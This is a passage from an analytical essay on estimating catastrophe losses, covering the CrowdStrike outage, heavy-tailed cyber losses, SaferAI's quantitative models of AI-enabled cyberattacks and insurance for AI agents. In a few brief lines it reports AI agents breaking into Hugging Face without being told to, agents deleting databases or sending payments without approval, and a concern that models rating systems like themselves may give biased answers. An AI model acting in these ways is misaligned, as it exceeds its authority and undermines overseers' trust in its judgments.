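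Delta Air Lines' reported loss also makes the lower estimates hard to believe. Gorelick (2024) reports that Delta's chief executive said the outage cost the airline $500 million. If he was right, one airline would account for half of Cyence's lowest estimate and 29% of Johansmeyer's. Delta had hired a lawyer to seek compensation, so it had a reason to estimate high, but even half that amount would be a lot for one company out of thousands. The true economic loss was probably closer to Parametrix's estimate than to $1.7 billion. It could be higher than Parametrix's estimate, which left out every company outside the Fortune 500.

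### The insured loss

Several firms estimated what insurers would pay. CyberCube, a cyber modelling company, released a global estimate on 25 July. A day later the insurer Coalition put the industry loss for US policyholders at $960 million or less (Day, 2024). Property Claim Services (PCS), the unit of Verisk that compiles insurance industry losses, surveyed the market and expected a loss of at least $250 million (Carrier Management, 2024).

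| Date in 2024 | Source | What it covers | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July | Parametrix | Fortune 500 without Microsoft | $540 million to $1.08 billion | 10–20% of the estimated economic loss |
| 25 July | CyberCube | Standalone cyber policies worldwide | $400 million to $1.5 billion | Cyber loss model, plus CrowdStrike's own insurance |
| 26 July | Coalition | US cyber policies | At most $960 million, possibly under $300 million | Less and more favourable assumptions |
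| 1 August | Guy Carpenter | Cyber insurance worldwide | $300 million to $1 billion | Adapted scenarios from several models |
| By 1 August | PCS | Cyber insurance worldwide | At least $250 million | Survey of the market |

Guy Carpenter describes its method in the most detail. Its analysts searched the catalogues of commercial catastrophe models for events like the outage. Some catalogues contained only deliberate attacks, and none of the accidental events was directly comparable. So the analysts took the closest scenarios and adjusted them to match the Windows versions affected, CrowdStrike's market share and the length of the disruption. They then removed costs that arise mainly from attacks, such as ransom payments and restoring corrupted data. This left the income that companies lost when their own computers or their suppliers' computers crashed. The analysts ran the calculation at several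 levels of intensity to get a range.

The insured loss was much smaller than the economic loss, mainly because of how the policies work. Cover for lost income usually starts only after a waiting period, which Guy Carpenter gives as 4 to 12 hours, and many companies were running again by then. Large companies also pay a large initial share of any loss themselves. Guy Carpenter estimates that the outage affected fewer than 1% of the companies worldwide that had cyber insurance. A forecaster who knew the exact economic loss could still have made an estimate of the insured loss that was several times too high or too low.

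### Which estimates held up

Nobody seems to have published a total for the claims insurers paid. PCS normally compiles one from insurers' data, but Artemis' *PCS designates CrowdStrike as a cyber catastrophe loss event* had no total to report at that stage. The closest substitute is Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike’s outage, one year on*, in which people in the cyber insurance industry called the financial impact negligible. S&P Global (2025) likewise wrote in November that insurers' cyber losses had typically been modest.

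This supports the general size of the estimates in the table. A loss of under $1.5 billion is less than a tenth of the $15 billion that cyber insurers collect in premiums each year, and they can absorb it. The outcome counts against an early estimate by the rating agency Fitch, which was much higher, according to the Society of Actuaries. But we can't tell from the word "negligible" whether $400 million or $1.5 billion was closer, and the difference would matter to insurers.

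The lowest estimates may have been too low, judging by one insurer's figures. Beazley expected a loss of $80 million to $120 million from the outage and left its profit forecast unchanged, according to PYMNTS's *Cyber Insurers Escape Impact of CrowdStrike Outage*. If the whole industry's losses had totaled $300 million, Beazley alone would have paid more than a quarter of them, which is possible only if it was unusually exposed.

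The agreement between the estimates is also less impressive than it looks. Guy Carpenter built its estimate with other firms' models, including tools from CyberCube, so its estimate isn't independent of CyberCube's. Every firm also knew how long the outage had lasted and roughly whom it had affected. The comparison therefore tests whether analysts can estimate the losses from an outage that has already happened, not whether they could forecast the size of the next one. Before July 2024, their catalogues had no scenario quite like the CrowdStrike outage.

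### How often such outages happen

As with Hurricane Andrew, a roughly correct estimate of the cost was no evidence that the estimate of frequency was right. CyberCube estimated a return period of two to six years for an event of this size, which is a yearly probability of 17% to 50%. The outage is only three times as likely if the yearly probability is 50% as it is if the probability is 17%. It would take ten to twelve years of records, on average, for the evidence to favour the correct figure by 20 to 1.

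That wait is short, but the estimate also depends on the reference class. Guy Carpenter lists five mid-size cyber events between May 2023 and July 2024, which it calls "Kitty Cats": MOVEit, Change Healthcare, CDK Global, CrowdStrike and Snowflake. That is about four a year. CrowdStrike was the only accident, and Guy Carpenter notes that few suppliers have such deep access to their customers' operating systems. A forecaster who counts only accidents by suppliers with that access has one event and doesn't know how many updates such suppliers send out.

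Accidents at cloud companies provide some more data. In October 2025 Amazon Web Services (AWS) had an outage lasting up to 12 hours, after two automated systems tried to update the same data at once. Nine days later a configuration change disrupted Microsoft's Azure. CyberCube estimated that the AWS outage affected more than 70,000 organisations and would cost insurers between $38 million and $581 million, according to Actuarial Review. PCS counts an event as a cyber catastrophe when the insured loss passes $250 million, so CyberCube's range is too wide to show whether the AWS outage was one.

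### Why a few losses say little about the largest

One event is enough to compare an estimated loss with the actual one, which makes size seem easier to forecast than probability. The main objection is that heavy-tailed losses, unlike hurricane claims on ordinary houses, can't be judged from a few events. Those events show the size of a typical loss, but most of the expected loss may come from events larger than any of them.

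The *Pareto distribution* is the simplest model of a heavy tail. If no loss is smaller than $10 million, the chance that a loss $Z$ exceeds $x$ million dollars is

$$P(Z > x) = \left(\frac{10}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger, and a lower exponent means a heavier tail. The mean is $10\alpha/(\alpha - 1)$ million dollars if $\alpha$ is above 1, and infinite otherwise. Suppose one forecaster uses an exponent of 1.5 and another uses 1.2.

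| | Exponent 1.5 | Exponent 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $16 million | $18 million |
| Mean loss | $30 million | $60 million |
| Chance that a loss exceeds $100 million | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| Chance that a loss exceeds $1 billion | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Share of the expected loss from losses above $1 billion | 10% | 40% |
| Median of the largest loss among ten | $61 million | $95 million |

The two forecasters agree closely about a typical loss, but the second expects twice as much damage on average and four times as many losses above $1 billion. Ten losses can't settle which of them is right. The usual estimate of the exponent from $n$ losses $z_1, \dots, z_n$ is

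$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln(z_i / 10)}$$

and its standard error is about $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$. For ten losses that is 0.38 if the true exponent is 1.2 and 0.47 if it is 1.5, while the two exponents are only 0.3 apart. An estimate of 1.5 from ten losses comes with a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 2.6, which includes exponents with an infinite mean.

The method used earlier for comparing probabilities needs about 130 losses on average to favour 1.5 over 1.2 by 20 to 1 if 1.5 is right, and about 110 to favour 1.2 by the same odds if 1.2 is right. About five losses were enough to detect that a forecaster's probabilities were ten times too low, but detecting this twofold error in the average loss takes more than a hundred.

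Averaging the losses does not solve the problem. The chance that none of ten losses exceeds $1 billion is 99% if the exponent is 1.5 and 96% if it is 1.2. The average of ten losses will therefore usually be too low and occasionally far too high. Both distributions also have infinite variance, so an insurer can't use the compound model's variance formula to decide how much to hold in reserve.

Insurers can keep their own losses finite by capping what they pay on each policy, but their customers bear any loss above the cap.

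### NotPetya and the exponents of real cyber losses

NotPetya, the most expensive cyberattack for insurers so far, shows how uncertain the size of even a single past loss can be. The malware spread in June 2017 from Ukrainian tax software to companies in at least 65 countries. It cost insurers more than $3 billion, according to S&P Global. The White House put the economic loss at $10 billion, which has become the standard figure, but RAND researchers estimated it at between $3 billion and $57 billion. Johansmeyer dismisses both ends of that range as extreme outliers.

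The insured loss also took years to settle. Verisk said its estimate had stabilized unusually quickly for a cyber catastrophe, but warned that a shareholder lawsuit over the damage to a FedEx subsidiary could change it.

Tail exponents measured from cyber data are low. Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette found in 2010 that the number of personal identities lost in a data breach had a tail exponent of about 0.7. This exponent doesn't apply directly to financial losses, because the cost per identity probably falls in very large breaches.

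Johansmeyer's dataset contains 24 events since 1998 that each cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars, and together they cost $356 billion. Two email worms, SoBig in 2003 and MyDoom in 2004, account for 41% of that total. Fitting a Pareto distribution to all 24 losses gives an exponent of about 0.5 (standard error 0.1), while fitting one to only the ten losses above $10 billion gives about 1.0 (standard error 0.3). If the losses followed a Pareto distribution, the exponent would be the same above any threshold, so the model fits poorly, and a forecaster has to choose which part of the data to rely on.

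The chance that an event above $800 million also exceeds $100 billion is 9% with an exponent of 0.5, but only 0.8% with an exponent of 1.0. Both exponents also imply an infinite mean loss, which is impossible because possible losses are finite. The probability of larger losses must therefore fall faster above some size, but 24 events aren't enough to show where.

Johansmeyer himself says that the data behind these fits are also unreliable. Many of his figures come from popular lists of the worst computer viruses. For the three largest events, he chose amounts supported by mi2g, a security firm that critics accused of spreading fear. If mi2g exaggerated the biggest losses, the true tail is lighter than in either fit.

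No event since 2009 has reached the dataset's average of $14.8 billion, and Johansmeyer thinks the record gives little reason to expect a devastating one. The decline is unlikely to be chance. If sizes had not changed over time, there would be only about a 2% chance of all seven events since 2009 falling below the average. But mi2g made its estimates about twenty years ago, so part of the decline may reflect a change in who made the estimates.

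The record is even weaker evidence about the extreme case. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, published a scenario in which an attack on the financial system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, and Actuarial Review reports that Lloyd's considers it a 1-in-30-year event. That is an expected loss of about $117 billion a year from one scenario, roughly nine times the yearly average in Johansmeyer's data. The gap doesn't refute the estimate, because even if the probability was right every year from 1998 to 2024, there was a 40% chance of seeing no such attack. The 1-in-30 figure may well be far too high, but critics need to base that argument on how such an attack would work.

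Agreement between models can't replace the missing data either. Guy Carpenter reports that the commercial models differ more about frequent, moderate losses than about rare, extreme ones. This is surprising, because modellers have the most experience with moderate losses. Perhaps that experience leads them to different estimates, while for extreme losses they rely on similar assumptions that no event has tested.

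### Taleb's argument about binary forecasts

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, argues that forecasting whether something happens is a different task from forecasting one's exposure to it. A forecast that a software failure will cost more than $1 billion this year is correct whether the loss is $1.1 billion or $100 billion, but an insurer might survive only the smaller loss.

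This hardly matters when tails are thin. If losses are exponential with a mean of $10 million, losses above $1 billion exceed that threshold by only $10 million on average, so the yes-or-no answer gives an insurer nearly all the information it needs. In the Pareto example, losses above $1 billion average $3 billion if the exponent is 1.5 and $6 billion if it is 1.2, and the same multiples apply at any higher threshold. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated on the binary question without knowing which exponent is right. Taleb concludes that a good record on such questions is poor evidence that someone can manage a heavy-tailed risk. Someone who is usually wrong about whether disasters will happen may even make money betting on them, if the rare correct bet pays enough.

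Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who ran forecasting tournaments for the US intelligence agencies, accepted the distinction in a 2013 paper with Taleb. He and two colleagues later objected that anyone who recommends costly precautions against a rare catastrophe is still judging its probability, even if they never say so.

Evaluators can ask forecasters for the probability that a loss exceeds each of several thresholds, or for a full distribution of losses. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.4% chance that a loss exceeds $1 billion and a 0.025% chance that it exceeds $10 billion. The second probability is one sixteenth of the first, which implies a power-law exponent of about 1.2 over that range. Evaluators can score each threshold forecast with the Brier score, or the whole distribution with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

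Asking for probabilities at several thresholds shows what a forecaster believes about the tail, which seems a good answer to Taleb's complaint about the form of the question, but two difficulties remain. The probabilities put no limit on the average size of losses above the highest threshold, so the forecaster also has to state a distribution there. Scores will expose errors at the lower thresholds fairly soon, but Brehmer and Strokorb's result implies that they will barely separate forecasters who give different small probabilities to a $10 billion loss, so beliefs about the largest losses will stay untested.

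### Scenarios for a shared AI failure

Nobody seems to have published a dollar estimate of the losses from the failure of a widely used AI model, along with the assumptions an insurer would need to check it. S&P Global reported in July 2026 that insurers worry about mass claims driven by AI, but that is a different risk from many customers losing the same model at once.

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which some property of an AI system, such as its computing resources, varies at random. The loss is zero while the property stays below a critical value, but above that value the system jumps to a new state and causes damage. Perrier argues that the losses then have a Pareto-like tail, and suggests that developers could limit extreme losses by keeping the property away from its critical value.

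The argument works under one of its two assumptions, that damage grows without limit as the property approaches the critical value from above. If damage grows as $d^{-k}$, where $d$ is the distance from the critical value, the losses have a Pareto tail with exponent $1/k$. But in Perrier's own worked example, damage is small near the critical value and grows with distance, so the tail is heavy only if the property itself takes extreme values often enough. The paper contains no data, so an insurer can't use it to determine which case applies or what the exponent is.

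CyberCube's range for the AWS outage works out to about $540 to $8,300 of insured loss per affected organisation. If a company that hosts an AI model had 100,000 insured business customers and went offline for a similar time, the same rates would give a rough estimate of $54 million to $830 million in insured losses. This assumes that customers can't switch to another model and that losing the model hurts a business as much as losing its cloud service. The second assumption is probably too pessimistic for a firm that uses the model to draft emails, but may be about right for one that runs customer service on it.

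Losses from an AI model that stayed online but gave wrong answers would be much harder to estimate. Guy Carpenter could leave most kinds of cost out of its CrowdStrike estimate because the crash was obvious, the fix came within about an hour and no data was corrupted. Customers might act on a faulty model's output for weeks before anyone noticed, and the loss would depend on how long the errors went unnoticed and how many decisions customers could reverse.

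## SaferAI's cyberattack models: multiplying probability by harm

Dollar estimates do exist for the risk that criminals and governments will use AI to attack other people's computers. In December 2025 SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published nine models of such attacks, which range from an amateur diverting a company's invoice payments to a state stealing secrets. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes the models and their results, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the method.

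Each model multiplies four factors:

$$\text{Expected damage per year} = N \times A \times p \times D$$

Here $N$ is the number of attackers, $A$ is the number of attempts each makes in a year, $p$ is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and $D$ is the average damage from a successful attack. The product of the first three is the frequency, the expected number of successful attacks a year, and $D$ is the severity.

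### Two models with the same expected loss

Suppose 10 attackers each make 5 attempts a year, 4% of the attempts succeed, and a successful attack costs $2 million on average. The expected damage is $4 million a year, and it would be the same if 8% of attempts succeeded and each success cost $1 million on average.

| | 4% model | 8% model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 50 | 50 |
| Expected successful attacks per year | 2 | 4 |
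| Average damage per success | $2 million | $1 million |
| Expected damage per year | $4 million | $4 million |

The average loss of $4 million a year isn't enough to tell which model is right. Yearly totals may vary more under the 4% model, which has fewer and larger losses, but that variation also depends on how much individual attacks differ in cost. Using it to tell the models apart would therefore require data on the costs of individual attacks.

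Counts of successful attacks can show which model is right. Four or five years of counts would on average favour the right model by 20 to 1, according to the method used earlier to compare probabilities of 1% and 2%. The average damage can also distinguish the models, and a few insurance claims might be enough if attacks of this kind all cost roughly the same.

Counts of successful attacks still aren't enough to estimate each of the first three factors. The 8% model predicts four successes a year, but so does a model with 20 attackers, 5 attempts each and a 4% chance of success. Testing the factors separately also requires counts of attackers and attempts. Separating the factors matters for prevention because different measures affect different factors. Stricter checks on who can use an AI model might reduce the number of attackers, while better backups would reduce the damage from each attack.

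### The baseline and the benchmarks

SaferAI's researchers first estimated each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no useful help. They took figures from police forces, government agencies, security companies and the press, mostly covering the previous two or three years, and a specialist reviewed each model. They argue that AI was too weak in that period to matter much. In May 2024, for example, GPT-4o solved only five of the 40 hacking tasks in Cybench (12.5%). Because it could solve some of them, a few of the attackers in the data may already have had some help.

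A baseline of this kind will be harder to find in future. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop of 22 experts, some from SaferAI, and warn that attackers are starting to use AI in ways outsiders can't easily see. Researchers may then have to measure AI's effect by recruiting people and comparing their performance with and without AI.

SaferAI then linked the factors to AI capability. It considered more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and chose Cybench and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty, picked five from each benchmark, and measured an AI system's capability by the hardest task it could solve. They modelled two levels of capability. At the "state of the art" level of October 2025, the best scores they used were 55% on Cybench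 and 12.5% on BountyBench. At the "saturated" level, AI can solve every task.

Those scores are a year old, and AI agents have become much better at hacking since. The saturated level is therefore probably the better guide to current systems, but it isn't an upper limit on the risk, because an AI system that already solves every task can become more useful to attackers without its score rising.

The benchmarks are also weak indicators for some factors. Neither tests the ability to deceive people, which matters a lot for invoice fraud. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about the project, SaferAI says relying on only two benchmarks is probably its approach's main limitation. It is adding other indicators, including more realistic hacking tests and incident records.

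### Nine experts and one scenario

SaferAI needed people to judge what a benchmark score implies for real attacks. It used a version of the *Delphi method*, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s. Experts give their estimates and reasons independently, a facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates. A three-round study usually takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026).

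SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They estimated the factors for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, in which criminals lock the company's files and threaten to publish its data unless it pays. For each factor and level of AI capability, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. Forecasters with strong track records then led an online discussion, and the experts made a second round of estimates.

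The scenario had ten factors instead of four, mostly because SaferAI divides an attack into steps that must all succeed. Small changes in the probability of each step can therefore greatly change the probability of the whole attack. If an attack has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of success once the previous one has succeeded, the whole attack has a 33% chance of success. If AI raises each step's chance to 90%, the attack's chance rises to 59%. Errors in expert estimates have the same effect. An expert who estimates 80% for every step when the true figure is 90% will put the attack's chance of success at 33% instead of 59%.

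The experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, varied far more than their estimates of probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew with the capability of the AI. Part of the reason is that a probability can't exceed 100%, while damage has no such limit. Because the models multiply these quantities and probabilities to estimate yearly damage, the result is at least as uncertain as the least certain factor, even when the experts agree closely on the probabilities.

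Experts also differed in how well they recognised that they might be wrong. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was far from the group's average. The correlation between range width and distance from the average was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another, with a mean of 0.38. This measures only how experts respond to disagreement, since nobody knows the true values and the whole group could be wrong.

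### How Monte Carlo sampling combines the estimates

SaferAI combines the estimates by *Monte Carlo sampling*, which means repeating a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each time, the computer picks one expert, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values to estimate yearly damage. The results form a distribution.

Using one expert at a time keeps a generally pessimistic expert's high estimates together. Otherwise, SaferAI treats the factors as independent, which could make the expected damage too low. Suppose each of the four factors is equally likely to double or stay the same. If they are independent, the expected damage is about 5 times the baseline ($1.5^4$). If they all double or all stay the same, it is 8.5 times the baseline. Jackson and colleagues think AI capabilities tend to improve together. But experts would have to estimate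 the correlation between each pair of factors, and ten factors have 45 pairs.

The distribution describes uncertainty about the *expected* damage, so it isn't the kind of exceedance curve insurers use. If the factors in the 4% model were known exactly, every draw would give $4 million, but actual losses would still vary from year to year, with no successful attack in 13% of years and three or more in 32%. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a given amount. They also think damage per attack probably has a heavy tail, as losses from shared software failures seem to, and that asking experts for an average and a range may not capture that tail.

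### Simulated experts

The nine experts covered only one scenario, so SaferAI used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to estimate AI's effect in the other eight. SaferAI described five cybersecurity specialists to the model and asked it for estimates from each one's point of view. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

SaferAI also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the humans. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. As a result, they estimated a much smaller increase in total risk, in some cases less than a tenth of the humans' estimates. They also gave narrower ranges and sometimes estimated less risk from a more capable AI system, which makes little sense because their instructions said the more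 capable system could do everything the weaker one could.

Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. They too found close agreement on probabilities and larger differences in the number of attackers and attempts. Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's report, so their results aren't fully independent of it.

Lorenz and Fritz's most useful finding is that their simulated experts often mixed the probability of a ransom payment into their estimates of its size. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 among those who do. The question asked for the size of the payment if the victim pays, but most of the simulated experts started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000, which is the expected payment over all successful attacks. If the risk model then multiplied that figure by the 30% chance of payment, it would count the chance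 twice and give $49,500. When Lorenz and Fritz stated the condition explicitly, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability. Opus 4.1's estimates started close to the human figures but reached 1.7 times GPT-5.1's at the highest level.

Lorenz and Fritz also tested simulated experts on questions with known answers. They hid an AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark and asked for an estimate based on the other agents' scores. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, much better than guessing the average score. But across all the models and benchmarks tested, the ranges the simulated experts gave contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases. Predicting a score from a table of similar scores is also much easier than estimating how many criminals will take up ransomware, so these results are weak evidence about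 the quantities on which humans and simulated experts disagree.

The opinions of five specialists simulated by one AI model also aren't independent. In the ransomware study, different specialists simulated by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same specialist simulated by different models differed by 4.8. After the simulated discussion, the difference between specialists fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. SaferAI could probably learn more by using several AI models than by writing more descriptions of specialists.

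Human experts are also an uncertain standard. In an earlier study of AI's effect on malware development, two human panels differed by 16.6 points on average, while GPT-5.1 differed from one of them by 5.0. Jackson and colleagues also caution that AI models are being asked to judge the danger of systems like themselves. More capable models might give biased answers, and the bias would be hard to detect without outcomes to compare the answers with.

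### Results for the nine scenarios

The expected damage was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios.

| Attacker | Attack | Expected damage compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Invoice fraud | Higher (largest increase) |
| One to three criminals | Data theft and extortion | Higher |
| One to three criminals | Theft and sale of login details | Higher |
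| About ten professionals | Forcing a company's services offline | Higher |
| About ten professionals | Ransomware against a small company | Higher |
| About ten professionals | Ransomware against a large company | Lower |
| Leading state-level group | Sabotage of a smaller electricity network | Higher |
| Leading state-level group | Sabotage of a larger electricity network | Higher |
| Most capable states | Espionage | Lower |

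It may seem odd that AI would reduce the damage from espionage. One reason is that the simulated experts thought the AI of the time would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The other is a side effect of the ranges. For quantities, SaferAI uses a distribution with a mean of

$$\text{Mean} = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

where $a$ is the lowest value, $m$ the most likely and $b$ the highest. If the most likely damage is $1 million and the range runs from $0.2 million to $10 million, the mean is $2.4 million. If the range is only $0.5 million to $2 million, the mean is $1.1 million. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the expected damage even if their best guess was the same. This probably made the increases in some other scenarios too small as well.

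SaferAI also calculated how much each factor contributed to the change in risk. Because the factors multiply, it measured each contribution by the logarithm of that factor's increase. For example, if AI doubles the number of attackers and multiplies the probability of success by 1.5, the risk triples, and the number of attackers accounts for $\ln 2 / \ln 3$, or 63%, of the increase. No single one of the four factors contributed the most in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker never contributed the most. Researchers could not use a record of total losses to check this breakdown, for the same reason that they could not use one to tell the 4% and 8% models apart.

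Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the models can help rank risks and show the direction of change. The rankings also deserve caution, because some differences between scenarios may come from how wide the simulated experts made their ranges.

### What data could test each factor

Attackers mostly publicise their successes, and many victims keep quiet to protect their reputation. Victims also can't report attacks they never noticed. These reporting gaps affect the four factors differently.

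| Factor | Data that could test it | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Police and intelligence records, leaked files from criminal groups | Too low, because unsuccessful attackers attract little attention |
| Attempts per attacker | Security companies' records of blocked attacks | Too low, because many failures leave no record |
| Probability of success | Successes divided by attempts, or controlled trials | Too high if failures are missing, too low if successes are missing |
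| Damage per success | Insurance claims, victims' accounts | Too high if mostly large losses become public, too low if victims omit some costs |

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts in a year and 40 succeed, with an average loss of $2 million and a total loss of $80 million. The records contain a tenth of the failures and half of the successes, and the average loss in the recorded successes is $3 million because victims are more likely to report large losses.

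| | Truth | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 116 |
| Successful attacks | 40 | 20 |
| Probability of success | 4% | 17% |
| Average damage | $2 million | $3 million |
| Total damage | $80 million | $60 million |

The recorded total is only 25% too low, but the probability of success is more than four times too high and the number of attempts is almost nine times too low. Missing failures don't affect the total, because they lower the recorded number of attempts and raise the recorded probability of success by the same factor. A model built on these records could therefore match total losses fairly well and still be badly wrong about the probability that an attack succeeds.

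Estimates of the relative change caused by AI may be less distorted by underreporting, since a constant reporting rate cancels out. But reporting rates are unlikely to stay constant if defenders start using AI to detect attacks.

Records of attacks often don't show whether the attacker used AI, so even complete data on all four factors would not isolate its effect. The forecasts also assume that every attacker in the scenario has unrestricted access to the AI system and that defenders don't respond by improving their defences. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that if damage was forecast to rise tenfold but real losses hardly changed, reviewers could easily investigate. SaferAI might reasonably answer that developers had blocked attackers' access or that companies had strengthened their defences. To make comparing forecasts with real losses a fair test, forecasters should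 say in advance how many attackers they expect to gain access and how they expect defenders to respond.

A controlled trial avoids some of these problems. Researchers give one group access to an AI system, withhold it from another, and compare how often each group completes a simulated attack. They could use the results to test the models' assumptions about the probability of success without waiting for real losses. But they would learn little about the number of criminals or the damage per attack, and they can test only AI systems that already exist. They also couldn't run a realistic trial of espionage by the most capable states.

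The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't help much to test these models either. All nine scenarios involve people using AI as a tool, but OpenAI's agents broke in without anyone telling them to attack. SaferAI says entirely new kinds of AI-enabled attack would need a different approach.

### Publishing uncertain numbers

SaferAI's main argument for publishing is a precedent from nuclear power. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the probability of severe reactor accidents. Critics attacked the study, and the commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But because the study's assumptions were written down, other engineers could dispute and improve them. The study also found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the large failures regulators had focused on, and the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 began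 with such events.

Regulators later set a limit of one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. By the rule of three, it would take about 30,000 reactor-years without core damage to confirm that reactors meet the limit. Nuclear engineers can partly avoid that wait by testing how often individual parts fail. AI risk modellers are in a weaker position because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, AI systems can fail in many ways that nobody has listed. The total from a set of scenarios is therefore best treated as a lower bound. A more detailed model can also look more accurate than it is when most of its inputs are guesses.

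A commenter on SaferAI's post made a different objection, that it might be better to ask experts directly for the total yearly damage. If attacks became very profitable, more criminals would attempt them and companies would spend more on defence. Experts can take these reactions into account, but a product of fixed factors leaves them out. If experts agree on all the factors but disagree about the total, their disagreement must be about the model itself, which SaferAI chose.

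SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and cited older research in which breaking a question down improved the estimates. It also worries that experts who estimate a total may each have a different scenario in mind. It concedes that the fixed structure is probably the biggest drawback of its models, and would like to compare both methods.

The comparison seems worth making, but an expert's estimate of total damage would have the same problem as the $4 million in the example. A compromise would be to ask experts directly for the number of successful attacks and the average damage. The experts could still allow for how criminals and defenders would react, and evaluators could check each answer against separate data.

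Publishing these two figures, the expected number of successful attacks and their average cost, would also be safer than publishing the full models. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted only trusted organisations to see the detailed scenarios and values, since these might help attackers. That precaution is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from testing the forecasts. Outsiders could test the two figures, which wouldn't reveal which steps of an attack are easiest.

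## Insurance for AI agents: pricing without a claims history

Insurers normally estimate the number of losses and their average cost from past claims. Allianz Commercial's *Companies Experience Sharp Increase in Business Interruption Losses* covers 7,888 claims from 2021 to 2025 by companies that lost income because they could not operate. The frequency of claims stayed roughly stable, but the average claim grew by over 30% a year in the last two years and now exceeds €850,000. An insurer with these records can see that it should charge more to cover larger claims.

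Insurers have no claims history for AI agents, which can delete a database or send a payment without anyone approving it. They can still use similar accidents, scenarios and the terms of the policy to estimate the size of a loss, but they have much less evidence for estimating how often losses will occur.

### Claims so far

AI claims are still a small part of commercial insurance. *Reported AI losses understate the true risk* (2026), a November press release from Allianz's business insurance arm, Allianz Commercial, describes individual claims worth millions of euros. Some involve accidents that claimants blame on faulty AI safety systems in vehicles, and others are lawsuits by shareholders who say executives misled them about AI. Allianz Commercial thinks these cases could easily cost the industry about $100 million in total, less than half of PCS's minimum estimate for the CrowdStrike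 outage. On current claims data, AI would not be among the top 20 causes of loss.

Few of these claims are about agents. IT-Online lists the four kinds of loss in the company's report:

- AI causes the harm directly, for example by giving wrong advice.
- AI is a material factor in a wider business or legal problem.
- AI helps a criminal.
- A company loses more from some other accident because it relied on AI.

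There were 22 shareholder lawsuits in the US over what executives said about AI by August 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025. Because these lawsuits concern executives' statements, the increase doesn't show how often agents make expensive mistakes.

Allianz Commercial calls the confirmed losses the tip of the iceberg. Its July article, *AI Risk*, argues that AI probably plays a role in many cyberattacks and business failures where nobody can prove it. Insurers may then record the claim as an ordinary cyber or crime loss. This is plausible, but Allianz sells insurance against these risks, and claims data can't confirm it if the hidden AI claims look like all the others. Insurers could learn more by having investigators record, for every large claim, whether AI was involved.

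### Incident counts

Allianz Commercial also cites the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which recorded 179 AI incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025. The count rose by 153% in two years, but that doesn't mean the claim rate rose. A claim rate is the number of claims divided by the number of policies, and the initiative doesn't count either one.

MIT's tracker uses reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection (MIT Risk Repository, *How is AI harming us?*). By its own account, the database has incomplete counts and lacks cost data, so insurers can't use it to estimate severity either. About half of the reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images, according to the MIT Risk Repository. An insurer covering an agent that processes invoices would probably pay for very few of those.

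The number of incidents also varies by tracker. The OECD's mostly automated tracker added about 330 reports a month in 2025, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. That rate equals nearly 4,000 a year, almost nine times MIT's count for 2025.

Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, compared four databases in a 2026 study, "Understanding AI risk". Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* reports that he found yearly growth of 29.7% to 62.2%, depending on the database. He warns against reading these figures as estimates of insurance losses, because they also reflect wider use of AI and changes in reporting and database coverage.

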